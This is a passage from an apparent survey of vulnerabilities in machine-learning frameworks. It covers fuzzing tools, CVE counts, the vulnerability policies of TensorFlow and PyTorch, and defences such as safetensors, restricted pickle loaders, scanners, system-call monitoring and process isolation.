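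IvySyn does not use coverage. The team compared it with Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer that Google built and uses on TensorFlow, and gave one version of Atheris the same type information as IvySyn. On 308 TensorFlow operators, IvySyn found a median of 71 crashes in about nine hours, while that version of Atheris found 59 in about 85 hours. Well-chosen awkward values therefore seem to matter more than coverage, at least when a tool works through Python as Atheris does. Qin and colleagues ran their coverage-guided fuzzer directly on C++ functions but did not compare it with IvySyn, so it is unclear which approach is better.

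The values in IvySyn's pools came from a study of about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and similar PyTorch bug reports. This makes the tool good at finding more flaws of known kinds, but it can miss a crash that only an unusual number triggers. Christou and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

### Comparing two results

Fuzzers can easily detect crashes, but they usually have no correct answer to check a calculation against. One solution is to run the calculation in two ways that should give the same result. FUEL, the tool Yang and colleagues used to find the TensorFlow convolution flaw, compares PyTorch's eager mode with its compiled mode, and does the same for TensorFlow.

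FUEL uses two language models. One writes small test models, and the other analyzes each result to guide the next test. FUEL runs each test in two modes. If a test fails in both, it is probably invalid, and the second model suggests a repair. If it fails in only one, or the results differ too much, FUEL treats this as a possible bug and tries similar operators. If the results agree, the second model checks which new lines of code ran and suggests how to reach others.

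Small rounding differences are normal, so FUEL accepts two results a and b if

|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |b|

This limit allows a difference of 0.021 for a compiled result of 20. It was sometimes too strict, and developers rejected five of the team's reports because the difference was too small to matter.

The team reported 104 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Developers confirmed 93, and 14 received CVE numbers, though a CVE number doesn't show that an attacker could use the bug. The catalogue lists one of the 14, CVE-2025-46148, as a wrong result from PairwiseDistance, but the team traced it to a compiler mistake in merging the steps that pad, reshape and split a tensor.

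In a 24-hour trial on PyTorch, FUEL ran 3,587 tests and found eight bugs, while NeuRI, which combines operators at random, ran 632,310 tests and found two. FUEL is slow because it queries its language models at every step. FUEL's experiments cost about $41 in model fees, or 39 cents per reported bug, not counting the time people spent checking and reporting the results.

The choice of language models also affects how many bugs FUEL finds. In runs of 1,000 tests, a free pair of models found two bugs, the team's usual pair found six for $1.68, and a pair that included GPT-5 found eight for $9.63. The numbers are small and all these models are now old, but tools like FUEL seem to improve as language models do.

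### Looking for relatives of known bugs

Comparing a framework's results in two modes misses any error that is the same in both. Old bug reports can help find these errors, because programmers often repeat mistakes when they write similar functions. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) used 376 past vulnerabilities, 278 in TensorFlow and 98 in PyTorch, to derive rules for choosing test inputs.

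Zhang and colleagues extended this approach with TransFuzz, which found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. They began with 7,466 old PyTorch issues. For each one, a language model identifies the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug and a way to recognise it. TransFuzz then ranks other functions by how closely their descriptions resemble the faulty function's, and adapts the test to the ten most similar. If it finds a new bug, it tests the next ten, along with the functions most similar to the one that just failed. Otherwise it moves on to another issue.

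In one old issue, a function that checks whether an NVIDIA GPU supports a certain number format failed on a computer without an NVIDIA GPU. It stopped with an error instead of reporting that the format was unsupported. TransFuzz adapted the test for this issue to the equivalent function for another type of processor and found that the second function returned a wrong result.

TransFuzz reuses tests from old bugs on other functions, and some of these tests make no sense there. In one old bug, compiled PyTorch gave different results for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz applied the test for this bug to a function that computes the remainder of a division, where order should matter because 7 ÷ 3 has a remainder of 1 and 3 ÷ 7 has a remainder of 3. To catch such mistakes, TransFuzz records what the program did at each step and has a language model check whether the test is valid and whether the failure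 matches the original bug.

The team also asked a language model whether each suspected bug was real. Only 31 per cent of the bugs it labelled real actually were, compared with 28 per cent of all the suspected bugs, so the model's answers were almost useless without the additional checks.

TransFuzz found 79 previously unknown bugs in all. Besides the 31 silent ones, it found 25 crashes in PyTorch, four in TensorFlow and 19 in MindSpore, a framework from the Chinese company Huawei. Twelve of the 79 have CVE numbers, with severity scores of at most 4.8. Only one of those 12 is a silent bug, so the CVE catalogue is a poor measure of how often frameworks return wrong results.

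### Testing servers with many requests

Inference servers need another kind of test because some of their flaws appear only when several requests overlap, even though each request may be valid and harmless by itself. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built to find such flaws and tested on vLLM and SGLang.

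GRIEF is a fuzzer whose input is a timetable of when each client sends a request, waits, cancels or disconnects. It shifts the times, adds or removes events and joins parts of different timetables. It monitors the server's delays, memory use and stored intermediate results, and keeps the timetables that cause unusual behaviour.

A language model can answer the same question in different ways, so a changed answer does not prove that something is wrong. GRIEF repeats a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token, or piece of text, where the two answers differ. If both tokens were about equally likely, GRIEF attributes the change to a rounding difference. If the original token was much less likely in the repeat, something other than the user's text probably influenced the first answer.

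The team reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed ten, and two had CVE numbers. Most of the confirmed ones involved stored results that leaked from one request to another. In one, a user's answer contained a wrong value from someone else's request. Another flaw let a single valid request to vLLM make other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first token, and then stop their answers entirely. A third crashed SGLang when requests for the base model and for customised versions arrived together under heavy load.

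The paper's breakdown by type covers only 13 of the 15 problems, so the ten confirmed flaws are the more reliable figure. Still, the team found these problems in eight-hour runs on each server with a very small language model, which suggests few people had looked for them before.

### Language models that read the code

In 2026 language models also began to find framework flaws by reading the source code, without running it. Conventional tools for analyzing source code usually handle only one programming language, but a framework's rules may be written in Python while the code that should enforce them is in C++. PyTorch's EmbeddingBag, for example, combines learned numbers for groups of words. Its Python documentation says that, for a one-dimensional list of words, the positions where the groups begin must also form a one-dimensional list. The C++ code once failed to check this. Finding that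 flaw requires comparing the Python documentation with the C++ code, which a tool limited to one language cannot do.

Several members of the FUEL team built a tool called PHOENIX to connect the two. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models first summarise 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 types of weakness from the CWE list. For each summary, PHOENIX finds related code and writes a compact record of how a tensor's shape, data type and other properties pass from Python to C++ and GPU code. Another language model then looks for places where the code relies on something that no earlier step has checked.

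PHOENIX found 31 new bugs in PyTorch, and developers confirmed 26 of them. The fuzzers run for comparison missed 30 of the 31. This shows that reading the code and fuzzing find different bugs, though not that reading the code is better in general. Confirmation by developers matters more for a tool that only reads code, because it may report a failure that cannot happen, while a fuzzer's report includes an input that makes the program fail.

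*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) combines the methods. Language models mark suspicious places in the code, and a fuzzer tries to trigger a failure there. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Maintainers confirmed 26 and fixed 23. The projects are general software rather than machine-learning frameworks, but the result is relevant to the libraries that machine-learning applications depend on, such as Pillow, where Anthropic used Claude to find the lossless JPEG flaw.

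### More reports for maintainers

The number of published flaws in open-source software of all kinds rose sharply in 2026. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,492 security advisories that GitHub reviewed and published between January and 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. TensorFlow has 421 advisories in GitHub's database, which goes back to 2017, and only one project has more.

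AI tools probably account for part of the increase, but the study doesn't show how much because it examined who fixed the flaws, not who found them. It identified 469 advisories with signs that an AI coding agent had helped fix the flaw, most of them from 2026. In 448 of these, the code change itself included a credit to an agent. The true number may be higher, since developers don't always mention such help.

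GitHub's reviewers seem to have kept up. Advisories from the same months that showed no signs of AI help waited an average of 19 days for review, compared with 35 days for those published between July 2022 and August 2025. However, much of the improvement came from a change in how advisories reach GitHub, and the figures do not measure the work of the projects' maintainers.

Maintainers have to reproduce each report, decide whether it matters and write a fix, however little effort the report took to produce. In Zhang and colleagues' simple test, about seven in ten of the cases that the language model approved were false alarms, which maintainers would have had to check if researchers had reported every case. Some research teams reduce this work by sending a fix with the report. PyTorch's developers merged 20 patches from the PHOENIX team, though they still had to review each one.

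## Why flaws are overlooked and disputed

The same few mistakes recur throughout machine-learning software, which suggests that its open-source developers overlook security. One way to test this is to compare the flaws they have fixed with those that received an official CVE entry. Lai and colleagues have figures for both, up to 10 January 2023:

| Project | Official CVEs | Weaknesses counted | Weaknesses per CVE |
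|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 | 5 |
| OpenCV | 35 | 563 | 16 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 | 217 |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 | – |
| Keras | 0 | 45 | – |

Most of these weaknesses had already been fixed in the code, despite the appearance of neglect. Apart from official CVEs, the team counted only changes that a project's developers had already accepted. These changes usually lacked a public notice that they mattered for security. Often there may have been nothing to announce, since most of the weaknesses were never shown to be exploitable.

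The differences between projects are also hard to interpret. The team searched for words such as "overflow", so a project whose developers describe their changes in detail will seem to have more flaws. PyTorch had 62,215 pull requests, almost three times as many as TensorFlow, but only a tenth as many weaknesses.

A high number of CVEs can be a sign of diligence. TensorFlow's developers were publishing numbered advisories by 2018. According to an early TensorFlow list, at least five from that year credited the Blade Team at the Chinese company Tencent. The developers later promised to confirm each report, rate its severity, fix every release up to a year old where possible, and publish an advisory that credited the finder. Academics and security companies value public credit, so this process probably attracted more of them.

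IvySyn, the tool that tests operators with awkward values, allows a fairer comparison because the same researchers ran it on both big frameworks. It reproduced 86 crashes in TensorFlow and 49 in PyTorch. If CVEs reflected only code quality, TensorFlow might have had about twice as many as PyTorch, not 407 times as many. Most of the difference probably came from how the two projects handled reports and how many people sent them.

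### CVE counts since 2023

Since then the two frameworks have moved in opposite directions. These yearly figures come from stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library* and stack.watch's *Pytorch Pytorch*:

| Year | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | – |
| 2020 | 35 | – |
| 2021 | 201 | – |
| 2022 | 164 | 1 |
| 2023 | 22 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 |
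| 2025 | 2 | 16 |
| 2026, to spring | 0 | 2 |

The first four TensorFlow figures add up to 407, the total that Lai and colleagues reported. They called the growth exponential, but they seem to have compared running totals, which cannot fall. The number of new entries had already dropped in 2022.

The number of vulnerability entries for TensorFlow fell sharply in 2023. Of that year's 22 entries, 21 appeared within three days in March, for flaws fixed in versions 2.11.1 and 2.12. According to the 2.11.1 release notes, reproduced on the package-tracking site ecosyste.ms, that version would get no more security fixes, and users should update or apply patches themselves.

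Qin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each found new flaws in TensorFlow in 2025, so a lack of flaws does not explain why new entries stopped appearing. A more likely explanation is that the developers narrowed their definition of a vulnerability. The new definition was in place by May 2024, but it is unclear whether they adopted it before or after the entries stopped.

Even the number of PyTorch CVEs for a single year differs between listings. For 2025, stack.watch lists 16 under one product name and nine under another, in *Pytorch Linux Foundation Pytorch*. On 4 December 2026, Debian's security tracker showed 39 PyTorch CVEs still open in at least one Debian release, 25 of them with 2025 numbers. stack.watch's TensorFlow figures are also incomplete, since its two entries for 2025 do not include the convolution flaw CVE-2025-55559.

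Part of PyTorch's increase came from outsiders who obtained CVE numbers without the project's involvement. OSV's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.10.0 with a severity score of only 1.9. Its CVE number came from VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database. According to the entry, someone had informed the project through a pull request, but the project "has not reacted yet". In December 2026 Debian still had no fix for this flaw or for eight newer ones in how PyTorch saves and loads files. Debian's list does not show whether PyTorch's developers had fixed any of these in a later version.

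Another part of the increase has little to do with PyTorch. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in known vulnerabilities across all kinds of software and connects it with AI models.

A framework's CVE count is not a good measure of how dangerous its flaws are. By mid-2026, RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* listed 432 CVEs for TensorFlow, and *Linux Foundation pytorch Vulnerabilities*, on the same site, listed 31 for PyTorch. None of these flaws was in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Public exploits existed for 260 of the TensorFlow flaws, but many are probably short programs that only crash an operator. Ray and MLflow have far fewer CVEs, yet CISA's catalogue includes flaws in both.

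### Security discussions without a CVE

Nguyen and colleagues searched developer discussions for unreported flaws. They started with 687,653 models on Hugging Face, followed links from these to projects on GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. Only about 1 per cent contained an explicit term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". The team therefore labelled 723 posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to classify whether a post concerns security. This brought the total to 312,868 security discussions, about 14 per cent of the collection. Only 320 of them, roughly one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE.

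That ratio is less alarming than it seems, because the team's definition of a security issue includes accidents that reduce a system's availability. The most common problem, found in 34.5 per cent of a sample of 753 posts, was incompatibility between files, frameworks or other software. One of these posts described a program that crashed because it did not recognise a file type, a fault for which hardly anyone would request a CVE number. Problems with code execution appeared in 22.6 per cent of the sample, including 85 mentions of unsafe deserialization.

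The classifier also made mistakes. The team discarded 116 of the posts it read, or 13.3 per cent, because they were not about security, which left the 753. One of the discarded posts was about extracting data from malware logs. If the same error rate applied to the whole collection, it would contain about 271,000 discussions of security. But almost half the sample came from Hugging Face, which supplied less than 3 per cent of the collection, so neither this rate nor the share of each problem can safely be applied to all the posts.

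Several posts can describe the same flaw, as happened after the attack on Ultralytics, and a complaint about an outdated library may concern a flaw that already has a CVE under the library's name. Still, if even one post in 50 described a separate flaw, there would be more than 6,000 such flaws, about 20 times the number of posts linked to a CVE. The study is good evidence that the CVE catalogue is incomplete, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many flaws are missing.

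Many developers notice security problems and look for a way around them but never report them formally. A classifier found 83,561 security discussions on GitHub from 2024 alone. One user, for example, called the automatic downloads in Hugging Face's Transformers library a "security hole". A Transformers flaw disclosed in June 2026 also depended on the library downloading code automatically.

### What the developers count as a vulnerability

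A formal report may still fail if the developers do not accept that the flaw is a vulnerability. TensorFlow's developers have long told users to treat models as programs and to run untrusted ones in a sandbox, but they have changed how they treat errors in the framework itself.

Under an earlier policy, TensorFlow's developers did not consider it a vulnerability if a model used the FileWriter operator to write a file, because that is the operator's purpose. They would have considered it a vulnerability if MatMul, which multiplies matrices, let someone run arbitrary code. In general, they counted any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or "terminate in an unclean way". A failed assertion in an obscure operator could therefore qualify, which helps explain the hundreds of entries in 2021 and 2022.

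TensorFlow's current policy is much narrower. Memory corruption in an operator counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". The developers ask anyone who reports such a flaw to demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Google's parent company, Alphabet. They also no longer count a model that brings down a server shared by several customers, because whoever runs the server can limit each customer's use or restart it automatically. A copy of the policy from May 2024 already contains the new introduction, in which the developers promise guidelines on what constitutes a vulnerability.

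PyTorch's policy, by contrast, grew more detailed. *Reporting Security Issues*, the policy supplied with version 1.13.1, was seven lines long. It contained a request to report vulnerabilities and a link to a page about rewards, but no definition of a vulnerability. By version 2.6.0, PyTorch's developers had added sections on untrusted models, untrusted inputs, private data and training across several machines, with a warning that none of these topics counts as a vulnerability. *Document CI/CD security philosophy* records another addition, on protecting the computers that build and test the framework.

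The policies differ most on flaws in operators:

| Situation | TensorFlow, earlier | TensorFlow, current | PyTorch 2.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's model reads or writes files | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |
| An operator corrupts memory | Vulnerability | Only if exploitable through a benign model | No specific rule |
| A model uses up all the memory | Not if TensorFlow exits cleanly | Not a vulnerability | No specific rule |
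| A stranger sends work to a training cluster | Intended for isolated networks only | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

Because PyTorch's policy has no specific rule for operators, people can disagree about each case. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) describes a flaw that lets someone crash a pooling operator, which shrinks a tensor, on their own machine. The entry states that the flaw's "real existence" is "still doubted" and refers to the project's warning about unknown models. The doubt is presumably about whether the crash matters for security, since anyone can check whether a program crashes.

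The policy settled another case, in which an advisory described how an attacker could run code by sending a malicious object to PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) feature for training clusters. According to GitLab's advisory database, the reviewers withdrew the advisory because it described "known functionality of PyTorch". The developers had already warned that the RPC feature runs whatever it receives.

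By contrast, the developers accepted the two flaws in weights_only as vulnerabilities, although exploiting either required a hostile model file. As Zhou's report on OSV noted, their documentation had called this mode safe, so a successful attack contradicted the developers' own claim.

### Is an untrusted model the user's own risk?

The argument for the principle is that a TensorFlow graph can read files and send messages over a network, so whoever wrote the graph can already do harm without finding a bug. They gain little more by crashing an operator or corrupting memory. Treating every such crash as a vulnerability would use up maintainers' time and bury serious flaws under hundreds of harmless ones. A warning to use a sandbox also protects people against undiscovered flaws, whereas an advisory covers only one flaw.

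Another argument for stating the risk bluntly is that users may take risks they would otherwise avoid if developers promise that loading a file is safe and cannot keep the promise. Google made a similar point when it stopped treating Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, though the Keras developers continued to repair it.

The main objection is that many users do not know they are running a program. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) distinguishes an explicit security policy, which the developers write down, from an implicit one, which users take for granted. Someone who loads a model with a trusted library may assume that only the library's code will run and that it will only compute a prediction. The centre wants developers to match the explicit policy and the software to these assumptions as far as possible.

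Google considered the danger of Lambda layers in older versions of Keras "sufficiently covered in documentation" and therefore not a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center nevertheless published it as CVE-2024-3660 so that users would have a clear reason to update. In its note, the center lists Google as "Not Affected" but tells users of Google's software to install a newer version.

The centre's decision made practical sense. Companies commonly use automated tools to check their installed packages against the CVE catalogue, and a warning that appears only in a security policy triggers no alert. Calling a behaviour a vulnerability can therefore protect people even if the developers were right that they had documented it.

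TensorFlow's current rule has another weakness involving inputs. A company's benign model may use an operator in a way that no public Alphabet model does, and customers may control the tensors that reach it. A researcher who finds a memory error in that operator cannot demonstrate it on a public model. The developers might still accept the report, since they request the demonstration but do not require it, and the underlying rule covers any benign model in production. But the request is likely to discourage some people from reporting.

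The principle is sound for formats that can openly contain a program, if users know this. It is much less convincing when developers offer a protective setting, because users reasonably expect the setting to protect them. It also doesn't justify leaving avoidable dangers in place. Ray's developers did not consider its lack of authentication a vulnerability, but criminals exploited it.

### Possible causes of neglect

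One common explanation is that people put research code into production. TensorFlow's developers, for example, made its eager mode for writing and debugging models, and it skips the shape inference functions and any checks inside them. They advise against using it to serve models, but companies can still do so. The developers expect the missing checks to do little harm because an attacker would need to control the model. Nguyen and colleagues cite a post complaining that users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had copied a command that opened the program to every network, exposing more than 1,000 installations to the internet.

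These examples show that the problem exists, but not how much of the neglect it explains. None of the studies compared code that began in research with code written for production from the start. The explanation also fits Caffe, which began as a doctoral student's project, better than TensorFlow. Google built TensorFlow for commercial products as well as research, and its operators still lacked hundreds of checks.

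A missing security policy could also be to blame, since people who find a flaw may not know where to report it. In *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub*, Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues (2025) examined 679 Python projects, each with at least one published advisory, and found no policy in 376. The projects with a policy scored significantly higher on eight of ten practices that an automated tool could check, such as protecting the main version of the code from unreviewed changes.

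This does not prove that writing a policy improves security, because a large project with paid staff is more likely to have both a policy and good practices. Policies also do not always change how people report flaws. After 58 of the projects set up private channels, people still posted 787 security issues in public, where attackers could read them before a fix existed. People with no formal connection to the project wrote 44 per cent of these posts, but members and regular contributors wrote many of the others.

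Companies that sell AI products have a similar gap. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 96 of 264 such companies, or 36 per cent, offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18 per cent mentioned risks specific to AI. This matters less here, because a general policy already covers flaws in a decoder or an inference server, which are ordinary software vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that many of the companies are young and put growth ahead of security, but they did not test this explanation.

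The lack of a security policy explains little about the largest frameworks. TensorFlow had a policy when it had many CVEs and still has one now that it has few. The explanation is more plausible for PyTorch, because its early policy gave researchers little information about which flaws the developers wanted reported.

Lack of maintenance is a much clearer cause, but it affects fewer people. Lai and colleagues chose their five frameworks as popular and "actively maintained", yet one of them, Caffe, had not had a release since April 2017. Its lack of CVEs therefore does not show that it is safe. Caffe has none partly because its most serious known flaws were in OpenCV and other libraries, so the catalogue lists them under those names. It is probably also because researchers see little point in testing a framework that hardly anyone uses and nobody will repair.

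In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, a study of open-source software in general, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined CVEs that appeared in the national database at least a year after the first sign of the flaw on GitHub. These made up 15.4 per cent of the 20,951 CVEs they could analyse. In a sample of 94, the most common causes of delay were late reporting to the database, misjudgement of the flaw's severity or relevance, and a lack of active maintenance.

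In the same sample, the median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The team deliberately selected slow cases, so the second figure is not typical of open-source software. The figures suggest that in these cases the developers usually repaired the code quickly but public notice came much later. For six of the 94 flaws, the patch existed before anyone had reported a vulnerability, which Sridharkumar and colleagues interpret as a sign of silent fixes.

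TensorFlow's upper_bound operator crashed if its input did not have exactly two dimensions. The flaw has a 2023 identifier, CVE-2023-33976, but its entry appeared only on 30 July 2024, according to stack.watch. *Safety CLI Team Uncovers Unpublished Vulnerability in TensorFlow* (Birney, 2025) credits a team at the security company Safety with discovering the unpublished flaw. The Keras developers likewise published no advisory when they stopped a type of weights file from loading pickle data.

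Fixing flaws without an advisory is the best-supported proposed cause because it directly accounts for the gap that Lai and colleagues measured. Omitting the advisory is not always careless, since a developer who adds a missing check may not realise that an attacker could have used the error, and an advisory also tells attackers where to look in older versions. But without one, people who stay on an old version cannot easily tell an urgent security fix from the thousands of other changes in a new release of PyTorch.

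The last proposed cause is that responsibility is spread across many projects. A change in another project's decoder made the lossless JPEG flaw in Pillow exploitable. The same unsafe use of pickle appeared in several inference servers, some of which had copied it from one another. In both cases, nobody was responsible for checking the projects together. TensorFlow's developers leave it to whoever runs a shared server to isolate customers from one another, and they do not treat a lack of isolation as a flaw in TensorFlow.

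This division of labour is unavoidable when an application uses dozens of packages, but it makes it easy for each group to assume that another has dealt with the danger. No study has measured how many flaws the division causes. The CERT Coordination Center's note on Keras gives separate advice to model users, creators and distributors, and to framework developers. A Lambda layer containing malicious code could pass through all four groups.

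## Which defences work

Most defences protect only one entry point, so an application that accepts uploads, downloads models and runs on a cluster needs several of them.

### Model files that contain only numbers

Hugging Face designed the Safetensors format to store a model's weights without any code. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the JSON header that follows, and the rest of the file is raw tensor data. The header lists each tensor's name, data type and shape, and the offsets where its bytes begin and end.

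In a safetensors file, a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape [1, 16, 256] holds 1 × 16 × 256 = 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes, so its start and end offsets might be 0 and 8,192. The loader checks that the offsets match the shape and number type, then reads the bytes as numbers. Pickle has an instruction for calling a function, and a Keras file can name a class for the loader to look up. A safetensors header can do neither, so an attacker who chooses every number in the file does not thereby make the loader run any code.

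The loader must still handle false sizes and offsets. In March 2023 the security company Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks examining the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none of high severity. One was an integer overflow when calculating a tensor's size, much like those in OpenCV and PyTorch. The consequences were milder because Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, which checks array accesses as the program runs. The error could stop the program but not overwrite its memory.

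The safetensors library also accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a Keras model, and some programs would then load the safetensors model while others loaded the Keras one. To demonstrate the trick, the auditors published their report as a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive. EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission the audit, reports in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that Hugging Face fixed this problem and that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution.

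The most dangerous problem was in Hugging Face's script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors, not in the format itself. The script opened the files with unrestricted pickle, so converting a malicious file would run its code. Anyone who converts a stranger's model therefore needs to do so in isolation or with weights_only on.

To run a model from a safetensors file, users also need code for the layers and for preparing the input. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the format therefore shifts trust to other components without removing the need for it. For a common type of model, the code comes from an established library, but a new type may need Python code from the same stranger who supplied the numbers. The Transformers flaw of June 2026 was in the components that safetensors does not protect.

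Safetensors has become the default format on Hugging Face's site, and its developers are working with PyTorch's to make it available in PyTorch, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a model in the older pickle format in March 2025, and about 21 per cent had no other format. Hugging Face has a tool that proposes conversions automatically, but 83.5 per cent of its requests had not been merged, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025).

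### Restricted loaders and scanners

People who need a pickle file can load it with PyTorch's weights_only setting, but this setting rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4 per cent), at least one model used a function or class that the setting forbids. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the setting off. Flair, a package for analysing text, does this in its loading function, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

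PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, uses a different list of permitted functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model needs, then blocks everything else during loading. In a test with 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it blocked all the malicious ones but loaded only 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Loading took about 2.6 per cent longer. An attacker might still find a harmful use for a permitted function, as happened with Keras.

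Scanners examine a file without loading it and look for functions or patterns known to be dangerous. They use little enough computing power for a website to run them on every upload, but their lists are never complete. Kellas and colleagues got one test model past two leading scanners by using functions missing from the lists, and another by calling a forbidden function indirectly.

Scanners can have flaws of their own, and they can miss even known attacks. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) announced three flaws in PickleScan, each of which let a malicious model pass. To exploit one, an attacker only had to give a pickle file a common PyTorch extension such as .bin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*. Digregorio and colleagues note that some scanners on Hugging Face's site still missed the Keras flaw CVE-2025-1550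 weeks after its disclosure.

### Monitoring what a model does

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), Digregorio and colleagues ran models and watched what they did to the computer. A genuine model does little besides arithmetic, so it shouldn't need to start another program or contact a remote server. If it does either, the file is suspicious, whatever format or trick the attacker used.

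The tool RE-MOAT monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It translates each call into an action with a specific target, so reading the model file and reading the computer's password file count as different actions. PyTorch and Keras each have one list of permitted actions for loading a model and another for inference, when the model makes predictions. TensorFlow has a list only for inference.

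To create the lists, the team ran 600 harmless models it had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst then checked whether each new action would be safe even if the model were hostile. If a model read one file in a directory, for example, the analyst might permit that file but not the whole directory. Checking one action took ten minutes to three hours. The lists had 4 to 21 entries each. The team estimates that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

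RE-MOAT imports the framework and prepares the hardware before it starts monitoring, because these steps produce many legitimate system calls. It sends one signal just before the model loads or makes a prediction and another just after, and checks only the calls between them. It records forbidden actions but does not block them, so it has to run on a machine where an attack can do no harm.

In the first test, RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks. Of these, 23 exploited eight CVEs, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. Another four exploited a flaw in Keras's TFSMLayer that was not yet public, and the last four were the TensorAbuse attacks on TensorFlow. The team used vulnerable versions of the frameworks or switched off their protections, and added no rules for particular flaws. The PyTorch and TensorAbuse attacks took effect during inference, so a tool that monitored only loading would have missed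 them.

In the second test, RE-MOAT loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which the team confirmed by hand to be malicious. Nobody inspected the rest, so the number of malicious files RE-MOAT missed is unknown. The test also covered only loading, and the team left out 10,815 files that needed additional packages. An attacker could exploit this gap by making a model depend on an unusual package.

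The third test compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 pickle models, most of which Kellas and colleagues had also used. The results depend on what counts as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 models as harmless, 18 of which did little more than print a message.

| Tool | Harmless models flagged or blocked, original labels (of 254) | Malicious models missed, original labels (of 80) | Harmless models flagged or blocked, new labels (of 275) | Malicious models missed, new labels (of 59) |
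|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| Fickling, a pickle analyser | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 16 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| ModelTracer, which looks for a few suspicious calls | 1 | 38 | 1 | 17 |

The new labels are reasonable for the 18 models that only print something. But unexpected code in a model is still a warning sign that an administrator might want to know about. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to weights_only, whose developers never meant it to load complete models.

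On a laptop, preparation took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and monitoring added at most about 3.2 seconds. That is fast enough for checking files before use. For constant monitoring of a running service, the team recommends a faster way of tracing system calls. RE-MOAT has no protection against a model that detects the monitoring and does nothing harmful until the monitoring stops. The team knew of no real model that did this, but attackers have had little reason to try while simpler methods work.

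### Checking input and isolating decoders

The easiest way to protect against malicious input data is to reject unsuitable files before decoding them. A photograph service may need only JPEG and PNG, and Pillow's function for opening images accepts a list of permitted formats. Such a list would have prevented attackers from exploiting the FlashPix, EPS and XBM flaws. Checking the dimensions in the header before decoding would also have stopped the tiny PNG file that made Pillow reserve too much memory. Neither check would have stopped the lossless JPEG, which has a permitted format and can have ordinary dimensions.

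An application that accepts tensors from users can protect operators in the same way, by checking each tensor's shape, data type and range of values. The developer has to know each operator's rules, which the framework's own programmers have often failed to enforce.

Isolation limits the damage when a bad file passes these checks. *FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits applications into five processes. Four run the framework's functions for loading, processing, displaying and storing data, and the fifth runs the application's own code. The operating system prevents each process from reading the others' memory and allows it only the system calls it needs. The processes for loading and processing data, for instance, cannot send it over a network or write it to disk.

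The FreePart paper gives the example of a program that grades scanned multiple-choice exams. A student could submit a crafted image that exploits a flaw in OpenCV's image decoder and shifts the coordinates where the program looks for answers, so that it misreads everyone's exam. With FreePart, the decoder runs in a separate process that loads images and cannot reach the coordinates, which are in the application's own process.

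In tests on 23 programs that used OpenCV, Caffe, PyTorch or TensorFlow, FreePart stopped all the attacks, which exploited 18 known flaws. It slowed the programs by 3.68 per cent on average. Most of the slowdown in such designs comes from copying data between processes, so FreePart delays each copy until a process needs the data. Without this method, the slowdown was 9.7 per cent.

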